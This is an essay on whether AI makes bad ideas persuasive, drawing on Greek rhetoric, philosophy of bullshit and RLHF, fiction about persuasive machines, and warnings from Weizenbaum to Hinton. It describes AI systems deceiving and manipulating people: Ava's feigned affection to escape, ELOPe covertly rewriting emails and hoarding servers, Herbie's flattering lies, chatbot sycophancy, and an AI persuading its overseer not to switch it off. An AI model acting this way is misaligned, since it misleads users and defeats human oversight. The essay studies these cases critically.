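# The fear that AI will make bad ideas sound convincing: stories, public debate and research

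## What the worry is and where it came from

Many people worry that artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in the form of chatbots, will make bad ideas sound convincing. In an invented example, a man wants to leave his job and open a café. His notes are clumsy but honest: he must sell 200 coffees a day to cover the rent, about 300 people walk past the door each day, and the last café on the street closed in the spring. He pastes the notes into a chatbot and asks for a business plan. The chatbot produces a document with headings, a confident summary, a paragraph about community, and a sentence saying that no other café currently trades on the street. Every sentence about the street may be true, and the plan now looks like one a bank might lend against, but two out of every three passers-by would still have to buy a coffee every day.

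A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to produce text. People who worry about such programs tend to confuse the question of how far a language model can change minds with the question of whether it can do so when the idea is bad. The answers could easily differ, since a program might change minds a great deal when it has good reasons to offer and hardly at all when it has none. Greek writers were already arguing about the second question, as it applied to human speakers, some 2,400 years ago.

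### The charge against rhetoric

Rhetoric is the skill of speaking or writing persuasively, whatever the merit of the case. In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, what he teaches. Gorgias boasts that an orator could go to any city, compete against a doctor before its assembly for the post of physician, and get the post if he wanted it.

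Socrates makes Gorgias narrow this claim. The orator is more persuasive than the doctor only in front of a crowd, meaning people who know no medicine. So someone ignorant of a subject can persuade other ignorant people better than an expert can. Gorgias agrees, and considers this a great convenience because one art can take the place of all the others. The charge depends on listeners who cannot check what they hear and a speaker who can succeed without having checked it either, which makes it narrower than a complaint that orators lie.

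Gorgias defends rhetoric by saying that he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. The skill that could put a quack in office can therefore also help the sick. He adds that nobody blames a boxing teacher when a pupil hits his own father, so teachers of rhetoric shouldn't be blamed when their pupils misuse it. Socrates is not persuaded. Later in the dialogue he classes rhetoric with cookery as a branch of flattery, which aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. He says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before children over who understands food, the doctor would starve.

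Aristophanes had already made a comedy out of the same complaint in *Clouds*, first staged in Athens in 423 BC. Socrates, Plato's hero, is the villain of the play and runs a disreputable school. Strepsiades, who is deep in debt because of his son's horses, hears that the school keeps two arguments, a Better and a Worse, and that the Worse one wins unjust cases. He wants his son to learn it so that he never has to repay anyone. The two Arguments then appear as characters and fight over the boy's education. The Better Argument says that warm baths make men cowards. The Greeks called hot springs "baths of Hercules", so the Worse Argument gets its opponent to name Hercules as the manliest of Zeus's sons and then asks who ever saw a cold bath of Hercules.

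The debate continues until the Worse Argument tells his opponent to look at the city's advocates, poets and politicians, and then at the audience. The Better Argument admits that nearly all of them are the dissolute sort he despises, so he gives up and changes sides. The Worse Argument has shown that his opponent is outnumbered, but not that he was wrong about education. Strepsiades's son learns the method and assures his father, who still owes the money, that the creditors cannot sue on "the day of the Old Moon and the New", because one day cannot be two days.

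Aristotle replies in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and better is by nature easier to prove and more likely to persuade, and that people have enough natural capacity for the truth that they usually reach it. If a court decides wrongly, he blames the advocates who argued the right side badly. He therefore thinks honest people should study rhetoric and be able to argue both sides of a question, so that they can see how the matter really stands and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He accepts that a bad man can do harm with this skill, but points out that the same man can do harm with strength, health, wealth or an army, and he holds that people are sophists because of their purpose rather than their ability.

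In modern terms, Aristotle is claiming a truth advantage: the same persuader will move people further when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Experiments can test this, but he mostly asserts it. He also concedes that the right side can lose through bad advocacy, so his confidence is justified only when both sides argue about equally well. If one side has a fluent and tireless advocate and the other argues poorly, his own reasoning implies that wrong verdicts will follow. His view is reassuring about chatbots if people with good cases use them as readily and as well as people with bad ones, and much less so otherwise.

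### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force. If the café owner shows his wife the plan and she changes her mind, he has persuaded her. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their judgement. If he waited until she was exhausted and then told her that a wife who loved him would sign, he would be manipulating her.

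In *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna counts influence as persuasion only when it is intentional and free of coercion and manipulation. For *rational* persuasion, he borrows a stricter definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person must bring another to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons, she must adopt it because she recognises some of those reasons, and he must intend all of this. The café plan fails that test if the layout won the wife over.

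The word "intentional" is hard to apply to machines, since many philosophers doubt that a chatbot intends anything. McKenna avoids this problem by treating AI as a technology of persuasion, much like radio or television, and attributing the intention to the people who use it.

Sophistry is unsound argument designed to win agreement. The argument about the baths of Hercules is a fair example. A similar argument about cafés would be that every big chain began with one shop, so the way to get a big chain is to open one shop.

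Paltering means misleading people with true statements. The line about no other café on the street is paltering if its writer knows that the last one closed and wants the bank to see only an open market. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sales pitch for an investment fund that mentions the strong past returns and omits the high risks.

Choosing which truths to tell can be surprisingly hard work, and there is a mathematical account of why. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, imagines a persuader who holds N facts and wants a listener to believe some claim E. He may reveal any subset R of the facts, after which the listener believes E with probability

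π(E | R) = π(E and every fact in R) / π(every fact in R).

The persuader's problem is to determine whether some subset of the facts raises that number to a chosen level p. Checking a proposed subset takes one quick calculation, but finding one is much harder because each fact can change what the others suggest. An empty street, for example, is a bad sign for a café unless builders are about to put up 400 flats on it. Thirty facts have more than a billion subsets. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete by showing that any fast general method for it would also solve exact cover, a classic puzzle long known to be NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

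Wojtowicz offers this as one reason why law, politics and public relations have needed so much skilled labour, and why people accept somebody else's selection of facts even when they could have looked up every one. But the proof concerns the worst case, and he notes that cherry-picking is often easy. The difficulty applies to machines as much as to people, so the theorem is not evidence that a language model persuades well. The model also assumes a trusting listener, who updates on what she hears and never wonders what the speaker left out. The result does explain why faster and cheaper search and drafting would matter. The café owner gets a flattering selection of facts in seconds, when it might once have taken him an afternoon or cost him a consultant's fee.

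The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) describes a speaker who, unlike a palterer who knows what he is hiding, does not care about the truth. A liar must think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it. A bullshitter picks or makes up statements to suit his purpose, with what Frankfurt calls "indifference to how things really are". Frankfurt approaches the idea through humbug, a related but politer term, using the example of a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants his listeners to think him a patriot, not to deceive them about American history.

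In Frankfurt's account, bullshit can be true, because the fault lies in how the speaker came to say it. It can also be carefully written. Some of his clearest examples come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people work hard on every word. Both points matter especially for machine-written prose. The paragraph about community in the café plan would be bullshit if whoever produced it never considered whether the street had any community to serve.

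Whether a *program* can be indifferent to truth is open to dispute, since Frankfurt's definition turns on the speaker's state of mind. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that other writers deny AI any beliefs in a meaningful sense, and they propose something measurable in place of a mind. For each of many statements they record p, the probability that the model gives to its being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question, and y, what the model actually claims, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

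BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. An honest model has r near 1 and so an index near 0. A model that systematically lied would have r near −1, and its index would also be near 0, which fits Frankfurt's remark that liars attend to the truth. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with the answers it gives when somebody simply asks. One can doubt that a multiple-choice probability deserves the name of belief and still find that mismatch worth knowing about.

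### How a language model learns, and what the ratings reward

A language model learns in two main stages. In the first, it practises predicting the next fragment of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely next time. The text includes textbooks and court judgments, but also sales copy, horoscopes and propaganda. Training at this stage treats true and false sentences alike, so the model learns what an argument for almost anything sounds like. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers or choose the better of two, and further training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it does a great deal to make a chatbot helpful. But the ratings reflect what people like. When raters can check an answer, they will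 often prefer a true one. When they cannot check, or when the truth is disappointing, a pleasing answer can get a higher rating than an accurate one, and training will then favour the pleasing answer although nobody asked for falsehood. Liang and colleagues found a shift of this kind in small, older models that they tested before and after training for user satisfaction. This is not inevitable, because a company can tell its raters to check facts and can reward accuracy directly.

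### Four forms of the worry

People who say AI will make bad ideas convincing may mean any of four situations, and evidence about one can be nearly useless for judging another.

The most dramatic version of this worry is a machine with its own aims that talks people into serving them. Novelists and film-makers have long favoured it. Such a machine would need both an ability to persuade and an aim at odds with the listener's, and measuring the ability doesn't show whether the aim exists. Doubts about whether machines have intentions matter most for this version, although some researchers don't require a mind. Liang and colleagues use "effective intent" to mean the outcomes that a system prioritises in practice.

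In advocacy to order, a person fixes the conclusion beforehand and uses a machine to argue for it, as Strepsiades meant to use his son in *Clouds*. All the aims are human, so we do not have to settle anything about machine minds first. The conclusion may even be a good one; McKenna deliberately considers campaigns for vaccination and foreign aid. He doubts that AI will ever persuade much better than people do, because people are fairly good at noticing when a speaker does not have their interests at heart. He worries instead that whoever can afford to build such a system can spread its arguments on a huge scale, and that a few powerful actors might come to dominate the arguments that everyone else draws on. This concern is reasonable, and would remain so even if each message were found to have only a small effect.

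Another worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Users of deployed chatbots have already encountered it. The café owner asks whether his plan is sound and is told that it is excellent and insightful. Because the bad idea was his from the start, an experiment that measures whether people change their minds could miss the harm. He believes what he believed before, but more firmly and with less reason to ask anybody else.

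Indifference is the least dramatic of the four. A machine writes fluently with no regard for truth, and nobody needs to have an aim or even a wish to please. If this is dangerous, it is because readers are used to treating good prose as a sign of thought. A clear, well-organised plan used to take hours to write, and a person who had spent those hours had usually noticed problems such as the rent, so good prose was weak evidence that the plan had been thought through. Now that a chatbot can write it in seconds, that evidence is worth much less, and readers may take some time to adjust. A single document can also fall under several of these headings. The café plan may begin as indifference, work as flattery when the owner reads it over, and become advocacy to order when he takes it to the bank.

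## Persuasive machines in novels and films

Long before chatbots, writers had imagined versions of all four situations, and engineers had designed machines to convince an audience of something false. In the first century AD Hero of Alexandria explained in his *Automata* how to make a mechanical puppet play, along with other wonders that would make temple-goers think they were watching the gods at work. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, traces some of the stories that followed. According to one medieval rumour, scholars such as Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. The tale ends with the destruction of the head, sometimes by a terrified layperson. Its moral is that mortals should not meddle with divine powers, and the quality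 of the head's answers hardly matters to the story.

Later writers took more interest in the listener. Readers can ask of each story whom the machine persuades, of what, by what means, and whether the idea is bad. The last question is easy to skip, and in some of the best-known stories the answer is far from clear.

### Machines with aims of their own

In Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927), workers live underground and run the city's machines. A young woman named Maria preaches to them in the catacombs, asking them to wait patiently for a mediator who will reconcile them with the rulers above. Joh Fredersen, the master of the city, spies on one of these meetings. He tells the inventor Rotwang to give his robot Maria's face so that it can destroy the workers' faith in her.

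The false Maria then addresses the same audience. She reminds the workers that they feed the machines with their own flesh, and concludes that they should smash the machines. They do, and the wreckage floods the underground city where they have left their children. The real Maria and Fredersen's son Freder rescue the children. The workers' grievance is real, but the idea is bad by their own standards. The robot succeeds largely because it has the face of someone they trust. Freder shouts that this is not Maria, but the workers recognise him as the master's son and attack him.

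In *Metropolis*, famous as an early film about a dangerous robot, the robot has no obvious wishes of its own. Its role is closer to that of a hired advocate, serving two men who want opposite things. Fredersen wants a riot because it would give him an excuse to use force. Rotwang wants to ruin Fredersen, whom he hates over a woman they both loved.

Ava, the robot in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to escape. Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, goes to the remote house of its chief executive, Nathan, to judge whether she has a mind. He talks to her through a glass wall over several days. She causes power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during them she tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. She also lets Caleb think she is attracted to him. When he learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory, he reprogrammes the doors to free her. Nathan explains that the real test was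 whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, the only way out he had given her. She and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house.

Caleb comes to believe that Ava cares for him, which seems to be false, and that he ought to let her out. Letting her out ends badly for him and worse for Nathan, but it isn't obviously a moral mistake. If Ava has a mind, Nathan is holding a person prisoner and is about to erase much of her. The film therefore works better as a warning about badly chosen judges than about bad ideas. Nathan picked Caleb himself, and more or less admits that he designed Ava's face from Caleb's taste in pornography. The Royal Society report objects that the film leaves the question of a female robot's intelligence to a non-expert man, selected because he will find her attractive. Caleb's lack of expertise makes him like the audience Gorgias needed, which knew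 no medicine.

The Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), is a rogue program with no body. Early in the first film, it convinces the crew of a Russian submarine that an enemy vessel is attacking them. They fire, the enemy vanishes from their instruments, and their own torpedo returns and sinks them. Later it imitates a friend's voice over the radio to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way through Venice. By the second film, it has flooded the world with false information and acquired a cult of human followers. As it takes over the nuclear powers' missiles one country at a time, advisers press the American president to strike first.

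The Entity corrupts the evidence people rely on, so they can arrive at terrible ideas without reasoning badly. A crew whose sonar shows an attacker, for example, has good reason to think it is under attack.

No machine in the three films wins by argument alone. Ava feigns affection, and the Entity forges signals. The false Maria does give the workers reasons, but she needs someone else's face before they will act on them. McKenna's definition of persuasion excludes manipulation, so most of this would not count. The machines that do argue a case are found in books.

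### A program that starts from the answer

The closest fictional match to the modern worry is a joke in Douglas Adams's comic detective novel *Dirk Gently's Holistic Detective Agency* (1987). Richard MacDuff, a programmer at the software company WayForward Technologies, explains how the company established itself with Reason, a program his boss Gordon Way conceived.

He says other people had already written programs to help with decisions. The user entered the relevant facts, and the program ordered and analysed them to find the right decision. The drawback was that the user might not want that decision. With Reason, the user entered the decision first and the facts afterwards. The program then easily built "a plausible series of logical-sounding steps" from the facts to the decision.

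Gordon was soon able to buy a Porsche, although he was broke and a hopeless driver. His bank manager could find no fault with his reasoning, even after Gordon wrote the car off three weeks later. WayForward never sold a copy of the program to the public, because the Pentagon bought the entire project. Richard says he has since studied the arguments for "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, and can see the pattern of the program's algorithms very clearly in them. He even thinks he can tell that the US Navy has a newer version than the Air Force.

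The bank manager accepts that a man with no money should have a sports car because he cannot find a hole in the chain of steps leading to that conclusion. The program does not need to lie or hide anything, because the user gives it *all* the facts. The café owner could enter "sign the lease", and then the 200 coffees a day, the 300 passers-by and the café that closed in the spring. Reason might present the passers-by as proof of demand, the closed café as a gap in the market and the 200 coffees as an ambitious but motivating target. Every figure would be unchanged, but the plan would still be bad. This is sophistry rather than paltering, because the fault lies in the steps and not in any omission.

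Starting from the answer can be legitimate. Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it, and a defence lawyer knows which verdict she wants. If every step has to be *valid*, a dishonest user gains nothing by choosing the conclusion first, because valid steps from true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Reason's steps, however, only have to sound logical. Practical decisions leave a lot of room for such steps because they depend on how much weight each fact deserves, and logic can't determine how much a driving record should count against buying a Porsche.

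A bank manager who knew about the program could protect himself without finding the bad step. He would only have to ask what it would have produced if Gordon had entered the opposite decision. The point can be put in numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds that the loan is sound, after hearing the case = odds before × (chance of such a case if the loan is sound ÷ chance of such a case if it is not).

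Suppose that 80 in every 100 sound borrowers could once present a faultless case, but only 20 in every 100 unsound ones could. A faultless case then multiplied the odds that a borrower was sound by four. Once every borrower owns a copy of Reason, they can all present a faultless case, so it no longer helps the manager judge who is sound. The case still looks as convincing as before, and he still can't say what is wrong with it, but he would do better to put it aside and look at Gordon's bank balance.

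A blog called End of the Shelf quotes the passage at length and connects it with sycophantic chatbots, which its author, a software developer, thinks can "spin themselves in whatever direction they're led". The author also blames users, since plenty of people love hearing what they want to hear. The comparison is a good one, but chatbots differ from Reason in two ways. Someone who uses Reason has to enter the decision he wants, so he knows that he ordered the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether his exciting new plan is sound also reveals what he hopes for, perhaps without noticing, and may take the reply for an independent opinion, which can make the real situation worse than the fictional one. It can also be better, because a chatbot may well tell the café owner that his sums don't work, whereas Reason cannot disagree with its user.

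The same novel contains an Electric Monk, a robot that can believe anything, so that its owner doesn't have to. People who used it along with Adams's machine for arguing any position would have no need to think for themselves.

Two later writers imagined more realistic persuasion software. *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a novel by the programmer William Hertling, begins with an ordinary office product called ELOPe (Email Language Optimization Project), which suggests changes to an email that will make the recipient more likely to do what the sender wants. The company that develops ELOPe also runs the email service, so the program can tailor its suggestions by analysing how the recipient has dealt with other people. John Walker notes in a 2014 review on his website, Fourmilab, that the pilot version works even on members of the project team, who know that the program has enhanced what they are reading.

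ELOPe uses so much computing power that the head of the division threatens to remove it from his servers. David Ryan, a senior developer, spends a night giving the program access to all the company's internal email so that it can defend the project by silently altering what people write to each other. ELOPe soon has 5,000 extra servers from other divisions. Employees who look into this too closely lose access to their accounts or follow false leads. Gene Keyes, who does work out what is happening, distrusts computers and uses paper print-outs, which no program can edit afterwards.

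The managers at Avogadro come to believe that a project deserves more resources. This is an ordinary belief and may even have been right at first, since ELOPe does what its makers intended, but the managers hold it because of messages that their colleagues did not entirely write. Hertling also shows how a program made to argue for whatever its users want might acquire an aim of its own without any dramatic awakening. Ryan supplies the aim in one night's work, and the program keeps pursuing it after he has lost control. Walker thinks it hardly matters whether ELOPe is conscious. He compares it with Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* even though almost nobody considers it conscious.

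In Ted Chiang's "Liking What You See: A Documentary" (2002), software changes the delivery of a speech but not its words. Students at a fictional college are about to vote on whether to make calliagnosia compulsory. Calliagnosia is a reversible treatment that prevents people from seeing whether a face is beautiful, and its supporters hope that it will end discrimination by looks. The day before the vote, Rebecca Boyer, who speaks for a group that opposes the treatment, gives an eloquent speech. The polls switch and the proposal fails, according to Writing Atlas's summary of the story. It then emerges that a public-relations firm had used software to adjust her intonation, facial expressions and gestures for the greatest emotional effect. Viewers of the original recording rate her performance as good, and viewers of the altered one rate it as excellent.

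The voters may have been right to reject a compulsory treatment. Chiang gives both sides decent arguments. His main character, a first-year student named Tamera Lyons, turns her calliagnosia off, enjoys being beautiful, tries to use her looks to win back a former boyfriend and then decides to turn it on again. The voters can reasonably complain, though, that tone of voice decided the matter for some of them. The timing also mattered. An earlier revelation that the same firm had paid students to argue against the treatment had pushed opinion towards it, but the truth about the speech came out after the vote, too late to change the result.

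### Flattery, and good logic from a false start

In E. T. A. Hoffmann's 1816 story "The Sandman", a student named Nathanael reads a gloomy poem to his fiancée, Clara. She advises him to throw it in the fire, and he calls her a lifeless automaton. He then falls in love with Olimpia, the beautiful daughter of one of his professors, who listens to his poems for hours without fidgeting and says almost nothing except "Ah! Ah!" Nathanael decides that nobody has ever understood him so well. Olimpia is an automaton, and the discovery drives him to madness and eventually suicide. The Royal Society report treats the story as an example of the fear that lifelike automata would deceive people. But Olimpia isn't hiding her opinion of the poems, because she has none. Her inventor built her to sigh, and Nathanael imagines that she understands him, so the story is an early case of a lonely man mistaking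 a machine's indifference for sympathy.

Isaac Asimov wrote about deliberate flattery in "Liar!" (1941). His robots may not harm human beings, and a manufacturing fault has left one of them, Herbie, able to read minds. Herbie counts disappointment as harm, so he tells people whatever they most want to hear. He falsely assures Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she secretly loves returns her feelings. He also falsely tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician, that the director has resigned and named Bogert as his successor. Calvin starts wearing make-up, and Bogert starts defying his boss. Calvin discovers the lie when her colleague talks about the woman he is going to marry.

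Calvin takes her revenge with an argument. Her superiors want Herbie to tell them what went wrong in his assembly. She points out that they will be hurt if a machine solves the problem for them, and equally hurt if he withholds the solution. Because he can't avoid doing harm, he collapses and never recovers.

Herbie fools experts on robots, including one who specializes in robot psychology. Their knowledge does not help because he tells them what they badly want to be true. He lies because of a rule that his designers added for safety, and in that way the story anticipates the trouble with training chatbots on people's ratings. Unlike a chatbot, Herbie knows exactly what is true because he can read people's minds, which makes him a liar rather than a bullshitter in Frankfurt's terms.

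Asimov's "Reason", published a month before "Liar!", is about a robot that reasons well from a false premise. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble a robot called Cutie on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. They tell Cutie that they made him, but he doesn't believe them. He begins, like Descartes, with the fact that he thinks and therefore exists. He then assumes that no being can create another being superior to itself. Because humans are soft, run on inefficient fuel and lose consciousness every day, he concludes that Powell and Donovan cannot have made him. He decides that his creator must be the energy converter at the centre of the station, which everyone there serves, and he calls it the Master.

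Cutie converts all the other robots. The engineers build another robot in front of him to prove that they can, but he replies that they only assembled parts the Master had already made. Powell concludes that a person can prove anything by cold logic if he picks the right starting assumptions. Cutie's weakest assumption is the one about superior beings, and the engineers cannot make him give it up.

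Cutie's belief is false but does no damage. When an electron storm threatens to knock the energy beam off target and burn part of the Earth, he holds it steady because he believes the Master wants the dials to stay where they are. The engineers decide to let him keep his religion. Cutie at least reasons forwards from assumptions he sincerely holds, so anyone who could change an assumption would also change his conclusion. Adams's program works backwards from its conclusion, so if a critic refuted one step, it would just supply another.

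### Bodies, extremes and rebellions

Most stories about intelligent machines differ from those of Adams and Asimov. The Royal Society report grew out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 participants, and its authors include Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, who study how people have written about AI. The report concentrates on the English-speaking West, where it finds that storytellers usually give intelligent machines human bodies and imagine either a wonderful future or a terrible one. Rebellion has been a common theme since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which the robots destroy their masters. One workshop presentation analysed the subtitles of more than 100,000 films and found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in those about AI. The report summarises expert discussion and does not count stories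 systematically, so its statements about what is typical are informed judgements.

The report offers practical explanations for the pattern. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in human form. They also tend to imagine machines doing human jobs. Film and television need visible bodies, and a human actor can easily play a robot. A story about a perfect world would be dull because it would lack conflict. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes.

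The persuasive machines discussed above differ between film and print in the same way. The false Maria and Ava appear on screen as attractive women. The Entity has no body, but its film-makers gave it a human agent for Ethan Hunt to fight. Reason, ELOPe and Chiang's speech software exist in print, where a writer can spend a page explaining why a letter was convincing. A bank manager reading a faultless loan application would give a film-maker little to show.

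Cave and Dihal have also sorted the extreme hopes and fears about AI into pairs, which the report summarises. The hope for longer lives is paired with the fear of losing our humanity, freedom from work with becoming obsolete, the gratification of desires with growing alienated from each other, and security with ending up enslaved or dead. A machine that talks people into bad ideas could contribute to any of these fears, but it is not listed as a separate one. Someone who took their idea of AI from its most popular stories would therefore be better prepared for an uprising than for bad advice that sounds convincing.

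Many people probably take their idea of AI from science fiction. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, Isabella Hermann cites a German survey in which 76 per cent of respondents had heard of the Terminator, more than had heard of any other AI machine from science fiction. British newspapers and websites often use its picture to illustrate articles about AI safety, according to the Royal Society report, which raises the concern that false fears distract the public and policymakers from duller problems. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) address a similar gap between the killer robot and the realistic near-future effects of AI. They interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction to find themes more useful for policy.

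Writers don't always imagine intelligent machines as threats. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. Japanese writers more often present an intelligent machine as a friend or a tool. A friendly machine can still give bad advice, as Herbie does.

### What a story can be evidence of

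A story is good evidence that someone could imagine a fear when it was written. In 1816 Hoffmann imagined a man who preferred a machine's silent attention to a woman's honest criticism. Asimov wrote about a well-meant safety rule that produced flattery in 1941, and Adams wrote about software that argued for a conclusion chosen beforehand in 1987. These dates suggest that people worried about persuasive machines before companies started advertising chatbots. Dillon makes a broader claim in *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge article about the AI Narratives project. She regards science fiction as a vast collection of thought experiments and wants people to treat it as "an important dataset".

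Treated as a dataset, fiction has an obvious selection problem, since anyone who looks for prophecies will find the stories that resemble the present and overlook the thousands that don't. Fiction also can't show whether a machine's persuasion would succeed, because the author decides who is persuaded. Dihal, in the same article, remarks that there would be no story if Asimov's laws of robotics worked perfectly. Similarly, Adams would have had no joke if the bank manager had refused the loan. Hertling and Chiang also made up the results in their stories that look like experimental findings: ELOPe influences readers who know about it, and Boyer's altered speech scores higher than the original. They could have written the opposite just as easily.

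Hermann warns against treating such stories as forecasts. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she argues that the all-powerful machines of *Terminator* and *The Matrix* also stand for oppressive institutions that nobody can oppose. She mentions the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, which replaces the human world government of Huxley's novel with an AI system, and suspects that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would do the same to the court. Heffernan goes further in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), arguing that literal readings of fiction do damage and that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence has fictional origins.

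This approach suits *Metropolis* well, because the film is plainly about class. It suits *Avogadro Corp* less well, because Hertling deliberately extrapolated from technology that existed when he wrote. Readers can compare his starting assumptions with real email software, although he invented the 5,000 servers. Adams didn't need to predict anything about software, because businessmen and generals were already making up their minds first and finding reasons afterwards.

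## Warnings from prominent people, and the doubters' replies

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was alarmed by how people responded to his program ELIZA. The program conversed by typed text, and its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It did not offer opinions or argue for anything.

ELIZA searched each message for keywords and rearranged the user's words according to a script. If a message contained the word "my", the program could also save the phrase that followed, then put it into a stock question when a later message had no keyword. In an exchange excerpted in Lapham's Quarterly's *Talking Cure*, a user typed only the word "Bullies", and ELIZA asked whether that had something to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but the program produced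 it because her message contained no keyword.

Weizenbaum was shocked that people wanted private conversations with his program ELIZA, that therapists suggested automated therapy, and that people thought he had worked out how to make computers understand language, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

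His evidence was a few anecdotes, and the only false idea in them was that ELIZA understood its users. The case is still striking because people came to believe this without hearing any argument for it. *The Limits of Computation* connects ELIZA with ChatGPT, suggesting that OpenAI probably chose a chat format for its model in 2022 because the format allowed it to create personas.

Another much-cited story has weaker support. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, twice played the part of an AI locked in a box and reported that he had talked the other player into letting him out. He never published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot judge what happened, and in any case both players were human.

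### A debate and a newspaper article

In February 2019 IBM's debating machine, Project Debater, faced Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, before an audience in San Francisco that judged the debate. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, and then each gave a four-minute speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary.

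Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience favoured the subsidies and 13 per cent opposed them. Afterwards, 62 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent opposed. Natarajan won because, under the rules, the winner was whoever changed more people's minds. But 58 per cent said that Project Debater had taught them more about the subject, and only 20 per cent said that Natarajan had.

The scoring favoured Natarajan, since nearly four-fifths of the audience already agreed with Project Debater's side before the debate, leaving it few people to win over. One debate also can't show how well machines argue in general. Subsidised preschools are a respectable cause, so the event could not test whether a machine can make a bad idea convincing.

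In September 2020 *The Guardian* published "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It was given an opening paragraph and instructed to write about 500 words in simple language and to "focus on why humans have nothing to fear from AI". GPT-3 produced eight versions, and the editors picked the best parts, cut some lines and changed the order. They said this took less time than editing many human contributors.

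The editors gave GPT-3 a conclusion and had it write the argument, which is how Adams's program Reason is used. GPT-3 did this less well than Reason. The published article is meant to reassure readers, but it also says that its author will not be able to avoid destroying humankind, because humans will program it to pursue misguided goals. Readers could not tell how good GPT-3 was at arguing, because they never saw the text the editors had discarded. They did learn that an editor could now get a presentable opinion piece for any conclusion in an afternoon.

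### The warnings since 2022

In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) recounts how Lemoine came to believe, while talking with LaMDA, that it was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and Lemoine then went public. Google had not designed LaMDA to convince anyone that it was sentient. Burtell and Woodside use the case to argue that a system may persuade people without anyone intending it, so they leave intention out of their definition of AI persuasion. McKenna keeps intention in his, so he would call what happened to Lemoine influence rather than persuasion.

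The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same case in *The Economist* in April 2023. He thought Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but was more interested in his willingness to risk a well-paid job for a chatbot. Harari argued that laws, money and religions all depend on language, so a machine that uses language well can affect them without having a body or a mind. He wrote that in a political contest "intimacy is the most efficient weapon", and that companies could now mass-produce intimacy. He was generalising from one engineer, though many others had talked to LaMDA and said nothing about its feelings.

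Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the risks of AI. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), the interviewer asked why people couldn't turn off a malevolent system. Hinton replied that these systems would be "very good at convincing people" because they would have learned from every novel ever written, "all the books by Machiavelli" and all the political scheming on record.

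He gave a fuller version in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said a superintelligent AI could wipe people out "just by talking to us", and that it would tell whoever was in charge of the off switch that terrible things would happen if they pressed it. He thought AI was already about as persuasive as a person. To show what talk can do, he said Donald Trump had managed to invade the Capitol without going there. But Trump was addressing supporters who already agreed with him, while the person guarding the off switch would presumably start out suspicious.

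In September 2025, Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* reported Hinton's remarks on emotional manipulation. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes the passage in which he said AI systems already know so much that "if you had a debate with them about anything, you'd lose". He also expects them to become better than people at emotional manipulation. Losing a debate is different from being manipulated, however, because a person who loses to a better-informed opponent may well have been wrong.

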